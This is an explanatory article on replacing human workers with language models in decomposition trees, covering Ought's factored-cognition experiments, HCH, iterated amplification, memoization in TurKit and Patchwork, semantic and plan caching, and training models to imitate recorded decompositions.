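# Language models as stand-ins for human workers in decomposition trees

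## What is a decomposition tree, and why replace its human workers with models?

A decomposition tree is a method of answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving each to a separate worker, and combining the answers. A worker whose question is still too hard can split it again. This continues until the questions are small enough to answer directly, and the answers then pass back up the tree to the original question. Each worker sees only one question, along with the notes and partial answers that belong to it.

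AI safety researchers took up decomposition trees in the second half of the 2010s as a possible way to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for one person to check. The workers were people in the first experiments, but most later experiments use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The tree's structure can stay the same when models replace people, but a person and a model can give different answers to the same small question, so it is not obvious what we can learn about a tree of people from a tree of models.

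### A small tree, from root to leaves and back

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran many of the early experiments. One example in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from the question of how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. The worker asks for the volume of a dime and gets back 0.34 cubic centimetres. This is the beginning of a Fermi estimate, a rough figure that one reaches by multiplying and dividing quantities that are each easier to guess. Suppose the rest of the tree runs like this:

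| Question the worker sees | What the worker does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub? | Asks the next three questions, then calculates | About 530,000 |
| What is the volume of a US dime, in cubic centimetres? | Looks it up | 0.34 |
| What share of a container do loose coins fill? | Guesses | About 0.6 |
| How many cubic centimetres does a bathtub hold? | Asks the last three questions, then multiplies | About 300,000 |
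| How long is the inside of a bathtub, in centimetres? | Guesses | 140 |
| How wide is it? | Guesses | 55 |
| How deep is it? | Guesses | 40 |

Each row is a node, meaning one question that one worker handles in isolation. For example, the worker who guesses the width of a bathtub never learns that the larger question involves dimes. The top row is the root, and the five rows whose workers ask no further questions are the leaves.

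The workers in this tree do three jobs. They split the question about dimes into questions about volumes, answer the questions at the leaves, and combine the replies (300,000 times 0.6, divided by 0.34). The workers at the root and at the bathtub's volume split and combine, while the others only answer. It helps to distinguish these jobs because a mistake in any of them can produce the same wrong result. Suppose the worker on the bathtub's volume replies "about 300", thinking in litres. If the root worker trusts this figure, the answer is 530 dimes, which would roughly fill a mug. One could blame the reply for omitting its unit, or the root worker for not noticing that the total was absurd. If the question had not mentioned cubic centimetres, one could also blame the split. Ought points out more generally that a wrong reply in the middle of a tree can spoil the final answer unless the workers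 who use it are careful, and that a mistake at the root spoils it in any case.

### What a worker can see and do

The context is everything a worker can see at the moment of acting. In Ought's *Patchwork*, an open-source program from 2018 for running such trees from a command line, a context has four parts: the question, a scratchpad for notes, the list of subquestions so far, and a link to the previous state of the same workspace (Ought's word for a node). The worker can then take one of four actions:

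- ask a subquestion, which creates a new node;
- write a note on the scratchpad, replacing what was there;
- open a pointer;
- reply, which finishes the node.

A pointer is a reference to data that the worker may not have read. Pointers let a tree handle texts too long to fit into a short message. For example, a question can read "Summarize the book #1", where #1 stands for the text of a novel. The worker who opens #1 sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the next few, which can be passed to another worker. Answers are also pointers, so the root worker in the bathtub tree could ask "What is #1 times 0.6, divided by #2?" without looking at either volume. Many nodes in larger trees consist of clerical work like this.

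A budget limits how large the tree can grow. In the scheme Ought describes, each node has an allowance of calls to workers, and a worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the allowance that subquestion may use. If the root has ten calls, it might allow up to six for the subquestion about the bathtub's volume. That subquestion uses four, one for its own node and three for its leaves, so the root's allowance drops by only four. Patchwork never implemented budgets, and its developers had to add a separate check to stop automated steps from looping forever.

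Models can replace people in the tree mainly because of one further simplification, which is to treat the worker as a "stateless map from contexts to actions", as Ought did in a May 2018 talk. This map is called the human policy, written H. Whatever the worker was thinking before they saw the context doesn't count, so several people can take turns at one node. Ought preferred this arrangement in practice, because a worker who asks a subquestion would otherwise sit idle until the answer came back, or gain extra time to think. Anything that produces the same actions from the same contexts can do the person's job without changing how the rest of the tree runs. A model that does a node's work in this way is called a stand-in.

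### Factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification

Three ideas explain why anyone wanted such trees.

Factored cognition is the question of whether complex thinking can be split into small, mostly independent pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its answers arrive at once, and each can delegate to 100 copies of its own. Which questions would you still be unable to answer? Ought noted that workers with pointers can carry out any algorithm, so if a tree fails on some problem, it is because people cannot find the right algorithm by piecing together short tasks. Ought's example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters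 has built up concepts and intuitions over weeks, and it is unclear how strangers with 15 minutes each could replace these.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the same arrangement without limits. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine, so Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but granted that it had plenty of problems. The definition does not always determine an answer, because if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and no one does any work. Nobody can build it, either. A commenter asked what a finite version could do with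 one day per person, ten queries each and ten levels, which would take about 1.1 billion days of human work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. He also defined variants that someone could build, including one in which a prediction algorithm guesses what the person would say after consulting the same system. This variant is already a tree of stand-ins, and Christiano pointed out that it can be no more capable than the predictor inside it.

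Iterated amplification is a training scheme meant to give the benefit of a huge tree without running one. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with a person and a weak model. The person splits a question, copies of the model answer the pieces, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to produce the team's answers by itself, a step that Ought calls distillation, and the improved model is used in the next round. Each round adds one level of splitting, so if all goes well the final model approximates a vast team of copies of the person. Christiano and colleagues expected that the trained model would generally not follow the steps the person had used to split the questions.

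### Why isolation matters

The workers are kept ignorant of one another to make their work easier to oversee. Each worker sees a single small context for a short time, so no worker can spend days building up a private understanding that the record does not capture. A reviewer who wants to know how the bathtub came to hold 300 units can open that node and see the page the worker saw. Ought hoped that a system which learned to imitate such steps would be easier to trust, because any bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. It called this a better starting point but "far from a guarantee".

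Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts judging a system by its steps with judging it by its results. Rewarding a system only for final answers that look good gives it an incentive to make answers look good, whether or not they are correct. For questions such as the effects of a vaccine over decades, the results also arrive too late to be useful. If each step is meaningful on its own, people can judge the steps instead.

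Because no worker sees the whole tree, each may act sensibly in their own context while the tree as a whole goes wrong and nobody notices. Ought proposed letting workers inspect the record of the whole computation through a pointer, but doubted that people who each saw only a small part of it would reason well about it. Using models adds a complication, because two copies of a model can have separate contexts but have still learned the same things from the same text.

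### From people to models

Christiano's buildable variants of HCH already replace the person with a predictor, but while models were weak, researchers also proposed the opposite substitution. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggested that people play the part of AI systems in safety experiments, because machine learning was then too primitive for realistic tasks in ordinary language. The paper mainly concerned debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and it cited Ought's trees of people as similar work. It also warned that human liars give themselves away through hesitation or tone of voice, so honest debaters may win these experiments for reasons that would not hold for an AI. The worry about stand-ins therefore applies equally when people replace machines.

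The most pressing reason to replace human workers with models was the amount of labour that trees require. Ought (2019) had more than 60 participants working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. A tree with six levels and ten subquestions at every node has 111,111 nodes, and at 15 minutes per node it would occupy that workforce for about three and a half years. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* recommends caching, which means storing an action and replaying it when the same context recurs, as an easy way to save labour. But Ought observed that automating 90% of the steps is not enough when their number grows exponentially. Adding one level to the tree above would multiply the work by about ten and cancel the saving.

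The thought experiment with the 100 copies assumes that answers to subquestions come back at once. Models that reply in seconds come close to meeting this assumption. People take longer, so the experimenter has to hand half-finished nodes to new workers.

The third attraction is repeatability. An experimenter may want to know whether a different wording at the root would have changed the outcome. People can't return to the state of mind they were in before they saw a question, so the experimenter must find new people and hope they are similar. With a model, the experimenter can run the same context a thousand times, changing one word each time. This advantage is smaller than it looks, though. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, a review of how psychologists use language models, points out that companies regularly update commercial models without keeping the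 old versions available, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a year later. Trivial changes to a prompt, such as reversing the order of the answer options, can also change what a model does.

In 2019 language models were not ready to do the decomposing. When Ought tried them on a dataset called Complex Web Questions, it got 30% accuracy. The group finished its experiments with human evaluators at the end of that year, and by September 2022 it was publishing a library for writing and debugging programs that chain together calls to language models. In the first tests of iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues also replaced the person, but with a hand-written algorithm, which could split the five toy problems they used. They said their results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

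### What a stand-in can be evidence of

An experimenter may put a model at a node for any of three purposes, and papers often don't specify which.

The model may be a cheap copy of a person, in which case the experiment is meant to tell us about a tree of hired people, or perhaps HCH. The copy is good if the model does in each context what the person would have done, mistakes included. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) applies a practical test of this kind, replacing the participants with model responses, keeping the design and statistics the same, and checking whether the conclusions change. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects and the way they interacted, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. A model that gets the direction right but the size wrong might be adequate for finding out whether splitting a question helps people,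 but useless for finding out how much. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, is more cautious about using models to rate AI systems, and concludes that they should supplement human raters rather than replace them.

The model may instead be a proxy for a more capable model that does not exist yet, in which case it need not resemble people. The experimenter wants to know whether decomposition will still work, or still be needed, when the workers are much stronger. Ong describes an asymmetry that applies here. A model's success at a task shows what is sufficient for doing it, but its failure shows very little, because the next model may succeed.

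The model may instead be the system that someone intends to use. Then it isn't a stand-in, and testing it on a representative sample of the questions it will face is enough to estimate its accuracy.

The same result can be very useful for one of these purposes and of little use for another. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) had models play the participants in four classic studies. Three studies came out as they had with people. The fourth was Wisdom of Crowds, in which many people estimate a quantity and their errors largely cancel out in the average. In that study, some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning the simulated participants were more accurate than people are.

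If such a model answers the leaf questions in the bathtub tree, it gives 0.34 for the dime every time, it guesses well about bathtubs, and the root returns a sound estimate. That is good news for a company that wants to sell a Fermi estimator built on this model, but it is poor evidence about hired people. People would guess worse, and the interesting question about a tree of people is whether the workers higher up notice bad guesses from below and compensate for them. This run doesn't test that, because the leaves made no bad guesses.

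Ought wanted HCH to capture a way of reasoning that people would endorse, not everyday human reasoning, so a model that avoids careless slips may be closer to that target than a hired worker is. I would give this limited weight, because a model can know the volume of a dime by heart without reasoning carefully about it. Future models will presumably know the size of a dime too. But the reason to build trees for them is to handle questions whose answers no single worker knows, and a tree with only easy leaves doesn't test whether that works.

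## How can a tree reuse recorded human answers for recurring subtasks?

The simplest stand-in for a human worker is a cache, which replays the action a person took when the same context came up before. This technique, called memoization, needs no model, and every action in the tree still comes from a person. The labour it saves depends on how often contexts recur, so most of the design work goes into making them recur more often.

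### TurKit: paying for each answer once

Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) built *TurKit*, an early system of this kind, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a web service that pays people a few cents for short tasks. They wanted to write programs in which workers build on each other's answers, for example by taking turns improving a paragraph and voting on each change. Such programs could run for days, and a crash halfway through would lose answers the programmer had already paid for.

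TurKit lets the programmer mark any costly step with the command "once". When the program first reaches the step, it buys the answer and writes it to a database. After a crash, the program starts again from the top and reads the stored answers until it reaches the point where it stopped. Because a crash loses so little work, TurKit crashes on purpose whenever an answer hasn't arrived, and tries again later. Over a year, Little and colleagues ran 20 such programs, which bought 29,731 pieces of work for $364.85. The largest program took 10.6 seconds to replay, whereas answers to one-cent tasks took four minutes on average to arrive.

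TurKit matches answers by their position in the run, so the fifth call to "once" in a rerun gets the fifth stored answer. This works only if the program does everything in the same order each time, and users often forgot that they had to store random choices too. Matching by position also means that if the same question comes up twice in a single run, the user pays for two answers.

### Patchwork: matching by context

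Patchwork, which Ben Weinstein-Raun built for Ought, looks up stored actions by context instead. This relies on Ought's simplifying assumption that the worker is a pure function, meaning it always takes the same action in the same context.

Patchwork stores each piece of data only once, which makes identical contexts easy to recognise. If two workers in different parts of the tree both reply "yes", the second reply gets the address of the first. Until a reply arrives, the program keeps a placeholder for it, then redirects the placeholder if the reply duplicates stored data.

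The scheduler is the part of the program that decides who sees which context. Whenever an action creates a context, the scheduler checks whether it has a recorded action for that context. If so, it carries out that action itself, which creates further contexts to check. Otherwise it shows the context to a person and records what they do.

Few contexts would recur if workers saw all the data they were handling. Pointers solve much of this problem. An unopened pointer is locked and appears only as a label such as #1. Ought noted that if a worker acts without opening #1, the action can't depend on its contents, so the program can reuse the action whatever #1 contains. Ought's example is finding the length of a list. The worker asks whether list #1 is empty, asks for the list without its first item, asks for the length of that shorter list, and adds one. The program can learn the general procedure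 from one recorded run of this kind and one in which the list is empty.

### Is this list sorted?

Ought demonstrated Patchwork in a short screen recording, using the question of whether a list is sorted. The trace below is reconstructed from the program's rules, assuming that the program numbers the pointers in each context from #1.

Suppose the list contains the letters a, b, c and d. Patchwork represents it as a chain, so that opening the list reveals two more locked pointers, one to the first letter and one to the rest of the list. A worker could check the list as follows:

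| What the context shows | Action |
|---|---|
| Is the list #1 sorted? | Open #1 |
| #1 is the letter #2 followed by the list #3 | Open #3 |
| #3 is the letter #4 followed by the list #5 | Ask "Is #2 no later than #4 in the alphabet?" |
| The same, with one subquestion | Ask "Is the list #3 sorted?" |
| The same, with two subquestions and both replies locked | Open the reply about the letters |
| The letters are in order | Open the reply about the rest of the list |
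| The rest of the list is sorted too | Reply "yes" |

The subquestion about the rest of the list creates a new node, whose worker would see "Is the list #1 sorted?" Here #1 stands for b, c, d instead of a, b, c, d, but the pointer is locked, so the context matches the one at the top of the table. The scheduler opens #1 without asking anyone and continues down the table. It needs a person again only when it reaches the list containing just d. Opening #3 then shows an empty list, which is a new context, and the worker replies "yes".

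Recorded answers are harder to reuse for comparisons. Both letters are locked when a comparison starts, so the scheduler can open the first one without asking a person. After that, the context contains an actual letter, and a person who has compared a with b has not yet seen the context that contains b and c.

Without memoization, checking this list takes 33 actions, 24 to work through the list and nine to compare letters. With memoization, a person takes only 15 of them. Each additional letter would need at most two human actions. Three more contexts arise from an empty list and from replies of "no", so 11 recorded actions are enough to work through a list of any length, apart from the comparisons. The comparisons need 703 recorded actions: one for the context in which both letters are locked, 26 for those with one letter open, and 676 for the possible pairs. Once these are all recorded,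 checking any list of single letters would require no human work.

### Affable: automating a whole language from two examples

Derek Elkins tested how far this reuse can go with Affable, a successor to Patchwork that he wrote in Haskell for Ought. Affable turns recorded human actions into program code that a person can read. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which everything is a function. For example, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives. The lambda calculus can express any computation, so a tree that can evaluate every lambda expression can in principle run any program.

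Elkins worked through two expressions by asking "What does [expression] evaluate to?" and answering the subquestions. One, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies the identity function to a copy of itself. The other, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), applies a function that returns the first of its two inputs. The recorded actions were then enough to evaluate all later expressions automatically, including exponentiation with numbers represented as functions and expressions that loop forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored actions as code.

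Two examples were enough because the procedure he followed, the CEK machine, has only a few kinds of step. It tracks the current expression, the values of the variables and the work that remains. Its next step depends on the form of the expression, so the contents can stay behind pointers. The second expression probably supplied cases that the first lacks, such as looking up a variable that isn't the most recent one.

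This result is strong evidence about the mechanism but weak evidence about hired workers, because Elkins is an expert programmer who already knew the algorithm, and the questions had an exact form. At about the same time, 7 to 10 volunteers per session were decomposing SAT reading questions for Ought in Mosaic, a web app without automation. Questions about a prose passage lead to many more contexts in which the worker has to read the words, and the test with lambda expressions gives no estimate of how often those contexts would recur.

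### Where replay goes wrong

Information that a worker needs can stop contexts from matching. In the sorting example, if each context shows the node's budget, the node that checks a, b, c, d might show 100, the next node 90 and the next 80. "Is the list #1 sorted?" then appears with a different budget each time, so a person has to take all 24 list-handling actions instead of eight.

Ought listed three possible remedies. The program could round the budget to the nearest power of 10, as Paul Christiano did in some of his implementations, so that 100, 90 and 80 all appear as 100. It could put the budget behind a pointer, so that a worker who wants to know it can ask a subquestion. Or it could use a prediction method that treats sufficiently similar contexts as equivalent. Rounding is the simplest, but a worker who sees 100 when the budget is 70 may delegate more than the budget allows.

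Budgets are still useful because without them replay may never end. Suppose a worker responds to "Is the list #1 sorted?" by asking the same question. A person who kept receiving it would eventually notice, but the scheduler would repeat the action until Patchwork's loop check stopped it. A budget that shrinks with every subquestion would make that check unnecessary.

People are not pure functions, since two workers who see the same context may act differently, and so may one worker on two different days. In its 2018 talk, Ought called the assumption that all workers are essentially identical "obviously false", but adopted it to keep the problem simple. Memoization makes the first worker's action the policy for everyone who would have seen the same context. If the first person to guess the width of a bathtub says 55 centimetres, every later node with the same question gets 55. An experiment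 about hired people then loses the variation among their guesses, because the tree repeats one person's guess.

How a system matches stored answers to questions also affects voting. TurKit includes a function that asks three workers the same question and buys more votes if they disagree. This works because TurKit stores answers by position, so it buys each vote separately. A system that matches by context would return the first vote three times, unless the programmer made the contexts differ or kept votes out of the store.

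A recorded mistake spreads in the same way. Suppose the worker in the sorting example sees that the first two letters are in order and replies "yes" without opening the other reply. From then on, the tree returns "yes" for every list whose first two letters are in order, whatever follows them. Because the mistake is in one place, a reviewer can find the bad action, delete it and rerun the tree. But the reviewer has to suspect a mistake first, and replay removes the later workers who might have reported it.

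Recorded answers can also go out of date. Ought considered it acceptable for workers to consult Wikipedia as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time needed to solve the problem. This condition is harder to meet when answers are kept after the problem is solved.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

A tree in which each node asks three subquestions, down to ten levels below the root, has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 59,049 = 88,573 nodes. If each node requires one action and each action takes a person five minutes, the tree needs about 7,400 hours of work. Automating 90% of the actions leaves 8,857 for people, or about 740 hours. Each further level roughly triples the hours, so automation lets the tree go about two levels deeper for the same amount of human work.

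The result is very different if a stored answer can settle a subquestion outright, so that nobody has to ask the questions beneath it. Suppose a person handles the root and each subquestion has an independent chance r of getting a stored answer. Each node that a person handles then leads to an average of 3 × (1 − r) more nodes for people, instead of three. The expected number of human actions is the sum of the powers of 3 × (1 − r), with one power for each level of the tree, starting with the zeroth power for the root.

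| What the store covers | Human actions, 10 levels below the root | Human actions, 11 levels below the root |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88,573 | 265,720 |
| 90% of single actions | 8,857 | 26,572 |
| 50% of subquestions, each with everything beneath it | about 171 | about 257 |
| 90% of subquestions, each with everything beneath it | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |

If r is above two thirds, each human node leads to fewer than one further human node on average, so the average total stays bounded however deep the tree is. At r = 70%, that total never exceeds ten. This is why Ought concluded that large trees require automating entire subtrees.

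Patchwork stores single actions, so it can run a subtree without help only if every context in the subtree is already in its store. If each context had an independent 90% chance of being there, a subtree of 13 nodes would run without help about a quarter of the time, and one of 364 nodes almost never would. The sorting example avoids this problem because its contexts are not independent. Once people have recorded the 714 actions, the store covers every context in every subtree.

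Ordinary questions probably fall in between. Small questions near the leaves are likely to recur, while the root question of a research problem may never have come up before. If people handled the root and the next four levels, and all the answers below came from the store, people would take only 121 actions, or about ten hours of work. But the store would need answers to 243 different subquestions, each of which takes 364 actions to work out the first time. Recording them saves nothing unless the same questions come up in later trees. To save more work, a system has to generalise to contexts that nobody has recorded, which takes a trained model.

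### Caches for language models

Exact matching fails when two workers phrase a question differently, such as "Is the list #1 sorted?" and "Is the list #1 in order?" Ought suggested in its taxonomy that automation could help by learning when two questions probably mean the same thing and by deciding when to hide values behind pointers. Developers of language-model services have since built rough equivalents of both, mainly to avoid paying for the same work twice.

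A semantic cache matches queries by meaning. It converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If a new query's embedding is close enough to an old one's, the cache returns the old answer instead of calling the model. Deciding what counts as close enough is difficult because queries that differ by a single word can have opposite answers, as with "Is 5019 greater than 300?" and "Is 5019 less than 300?"

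*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) credits vCache, an earlier system, with finding that right and wrong matches overlap heavily in similarity scores, so no single threshold separates them. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) notes that even a model that ranks true matches above false ones can produce many wrong hits at a fixed threshold.

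*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a cache for business data that uses a language model to translate each question into a standard form, then looks for an exact match. The cache produced no wrong hits on 1,395 controlled queries, which were rewordings of clear questions. On 63 questions written to be ambiguous, the model found the intended form only 44.4% of the time, and 30 of its translations were valid queries with the wrong meaning. Additional checks reduced the 30 to nine but also rejected 54% of the questions.

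Workers in a decomposition tree often write short questions with little background, so their questions are more likely to resemble the ambiguous set. A wrong-hit rate that is tolerable for a chatbot may also be too high for a tree. If each stored action independently had a 1% chance of being wrong for its context, a subtree of 364 replayed actions would contain at least one wrong hit more than 97% of the time.

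One response is to set an error budget, meaning a limit on the share of wrong answers, and let the cache choose its own threshold. vCache does this separately for each stored entry. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes a cache that learns when it finds no match, because the model then answers the query and its answer shows whether reusing a stored one would have been right. The cache also keeps a running account of its errors. Statistical guarantees of this type generally hold only if future queries resemble past ones. In a tree, changing how people split the root question changes all the questions below it, so an experimenter who tries a new split could lose the guarantee.

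Another response is to have a language model judge the proposed matches. Krites, the system in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, does this in the background after the user has received an answer, so a wrong approval can affect only later queries. If the judge wrongly approves 5% of the matches and approved entries serve 20% of the traffic, wrong approvals add at most one percentage point to the error rate.

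Plan caching stores the way a task was split up, not its answer, which makes it closer to what Patchwork does. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in which a large model plans and a small one carries out the steps. After a successful run, the system removes names and numbers from the plan and stores the remaining template under a keyword. For example, the template for averaging the numbers in a document goes under "mean calculation". When a later task produces the same keyword, a small model fills in the template with the new details, so the large model is not needed. Removing the details has the same purpose as locking a pointer, because one plan for finding a company's revenue can then be used for every company.

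On average across their tests, this reduced costs by 50.31% and waiting time by 27.28%, while keeping 96.61% of the accuracy of a system that always used the large planner. On GAIA, a collection of varied tasks for AI assistants, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell only from 37.58% to 36.97%. Zhang and colleagues also tried an ordinary semantic cache on the same kind of work, but its wrong matches reduced accuracy substantially. On a set of financial questions, storing full records of earlier runs gave 72.00% accuracy, against 85.50% for storing templates, because the small model had trouble with long, unfiltered histories.

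*AgenticCache* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that act in physical or simulated environments, where the same plans tend to follow one another. In the GPT-5 runs it analyzed, the current plan was a good predictor of the next, so a cache can often supply the next plan without calling the model.

These savings are useful to a company that pays for millions of calls, but in a tree that splits three ways, halving the cost pays for less than one extra level. The figures are also for models replacing other models. Replaying a stored human action saves minutes of a person's time instead of a fraction of a cent, so the case for caching is stronger in a human-run tree, but a wrong cache hit does just as much damage there.

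### Which nodes to hand over together

A hybrid tree has people at some nodes and stored answers, programs or models at the others. Assigning each node to whichever worker handles it best can be a mistake, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to show why. In the model, a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have an AI do it and check the result, or have an AI do several consecutive steps and check only the last result. The paper calls this third option an AI chain.

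If a person repeats the whole chain until the AI succeeds, and each attempt takes t minutes to request and check, the expected time is t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), where qᵢ is the probability that the AI completes step i. Each attempt needs only one check, however many steps the chain has, but every added step lowers the chance of success.

The part of the bathtub tree that estimates the tub's volume has four steps: three guesses and a multiplication. If a check takes one minute and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking the steps separately takes 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4 minutes. Having the AI do all four steps and checking only the volume takes 1 / 0.9⁴, or about 1.5 minutes. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, separate checks would be slightly faster, at 6.7 minutes against 7.7.

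The position of the difficult steps therefore matters as well as their number. In an example by Demirer and colleagues, half the steps are easy for the AI and half are so hard that a person should do them by hand, at five minutes each. With ten alternating steps, the job takes 30 minutes because the person has to check each easy step separately. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers them all and the job takes 26 minutes. It can even be worth giving the AI a step that a person would do better, if that step sits between two that the AI is already doing.

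Demirer and colleagues compared the model with data on occupations and on the tasks people give to AI. Steps that AI performs did tend to occur in consecutive blocks, and jobs whose AI-friendly steps were scattered used AI less. A language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, so the evidence is only suggestive. It also concerns jobs rather than question trees.

Applied to a tree, the model favours handing over a whole subtree and putting a person at its top. This agrees with the arithmetic above, but two of the model's assumptions may fail. The first is that the person recognises a bad result. A bathtub of 300 cubic centimetres is easy to reject, but one 10 centimetres too wide gives a plausible volume. The second is that another attempt may succeed. A language model may give a different answer the second time, but a memoized subtree always returns the same one.

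Experimenters have different priorities from firms. Volunteers in Mosaic took one to two hours to answer reading questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes, so most trees were unfinished after their one-hour sessions. Ought responded by adding "oracles", people with unlimited budgets and the full background information. The oracles directly answered the subquestions least useful for testing whether decomposition works and left the rest to the isolated workers. A model could now do the oracles' job at little cost, but the experimenter would still have to decide which subtrees are uninformative before anyone had worked on them. A wrong guess could remove the part of the tree that would have failed.

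## How are models trained to imitate workers from recorded decompositions?

With a cache, a person has to handle any context that hasn't been recorded. A trained model can act in these new contexts too, because it learns patterns in what people did and generalizes from them. But it always produces some action, even when the recorded data gives it no good basis for one.

Developers can train a model on recorded decompositions in two ways. In imitation, each training example is a single step, consisting of a context and the subquestion or reply that the worker produced in it. The trained model can then take over a node without changing the tree's structure. In distillation, each example contains only the question at the top of a tree and the final answer, and the trained model replaces the whole tree. Iterated amplification uses both methods.

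### The four processes of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the expert H and the model they want to train X. They add a second model, H′, which learns to predict what the expert does. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question, and the expert answers it with help from X. The expert asks a subquestion, X answers it, the expert asks another, and after a fixed number of these the expert writes a final answer. The system stores the whole exchange.
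2. H′ trains on the stored exchanges, learning to predict each subquestion and each final answer.
3. The system draws many more questions and answers them in the same way, with H′ in the expert's place. It keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs.

H′ is the imitator and X is the distilled model. The expert works only in the first process, and the third process can produce training data for as long as the computers run.

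One of the test problems shows how X improves. A permutation of 64 items is a rule that sends each item to another item or to itself, with no two items going to the same place. The question is where an item ends up after, say, 13 applications of the rule. The expert asks where the item ends up after six applications, where that result ends up after six more, and where the new result goes after one more. X answers the first two subquestions. Christiano and colleagues call the last a primitive question, and the system answers it correctly from the data.

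At the start X answers at random, so the expert can handle only two or three applications of the rule, which need no help from X. X learns to copy these answers. The expert can then combine them to handle four to seven applications, X learns those, and after three more rounds X can handle 63. The written-out procedure would look up the rule 63 times, whereas the trained X answers directly. Accuracy drops slightly at each level, because the expert needs several correct answers from X on easier questions to get one harder question right.

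### Thousands of steps instead of millions of answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems of this kind:

| Problem | Typical question | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable, given a list of definitions that refer to one another? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does this item end up after 13 applications of the rule? | 7,000 |
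| Wildcard search | What do the values add up to over all inputs that match this pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate these two points in a network? | 24,000 |

For comparison, models trained in the ordinary way on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five problems without the correct answers to the full questions. It was at worst modestly slower and used about twice as much computation per question.

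This saves a large amount of expert work. At a minute each, 24,000 queries would take one person ten working weeks, while ten million answers would take about 80 years. H′ needs far fewer examples because it only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies. Halving the number of applications works the same way for every permutation, so a few thousand examples can teach it. X still trains on a huge number of answers, but H′ and X produce them.

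The expert in all five problems was a hand-written script, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks. A script is also about as easy to imitate as an expert can be, because it always takes the same kind of step in the same kind of context. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more data, perhaps with a high-quality language model as H′.

The script is also unusually careful. In the shortest-path problem, it asks for the first point on the route and then checks whether that point is next to the start. If it isn't, the script returns a question mark instead of a number. A hired worker would have to think of such a check, and one isn't possible for many real questions.

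X can only help with subquestions that resemble those it has trained on, so the training questions have to cover whatever the expert might ask. The designers of the toy problems could ensure this by hand because they had written the script and knew every subquestion it could produce. Choosing training questions is harder for a tree of people working on a research problem, because nobody has a list of the subquestions they might ask.

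### Predicting what people conclude after thinking

Ought had already tried to train models to imitate real people in a project with researchers at the University of Oxford. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's page introducing the project, connects it to trees through distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a tree's answers. While the tree is still small, this is much like learning to predict people's considered answers. Those answers are expensive to collect, so the researchers wanted to know whether a model could learn to predict them mostly from people's quick guesses.

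Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 volunteers. Some questions were Fermi comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. For these, each person gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute and again during a final three minutes. Other questions asked whether a politician's statement was true. People could search the web for these and had up to eight minutes in total.

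The algorithms had to predict the final probability. Evans and colleagues scored them by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and the actual probability:

| Method | Fermi comparisons | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Regression on other people's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
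| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The regression was the best method without access to the truth. Its predictions on political statements were typically off by about 35 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%. It used only other people's responses to the same question and did not use the question's wording or the person's identity. It is therefore useless for questions nobody has answered yet, and most nodes in a new tree contain such questions.

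The method in the last row of the table is told whether each statement is true and predicts people's average response to true or false statements. Its error is still 0.11, so much of the difficulty remains even when the right answer is known. People respond differently to the same question, and an imitator can't predict which person will answer it. This matters less in a tree, where the imitator only has to produce an action that a competent worker might have taken, not predict a particular person's action.

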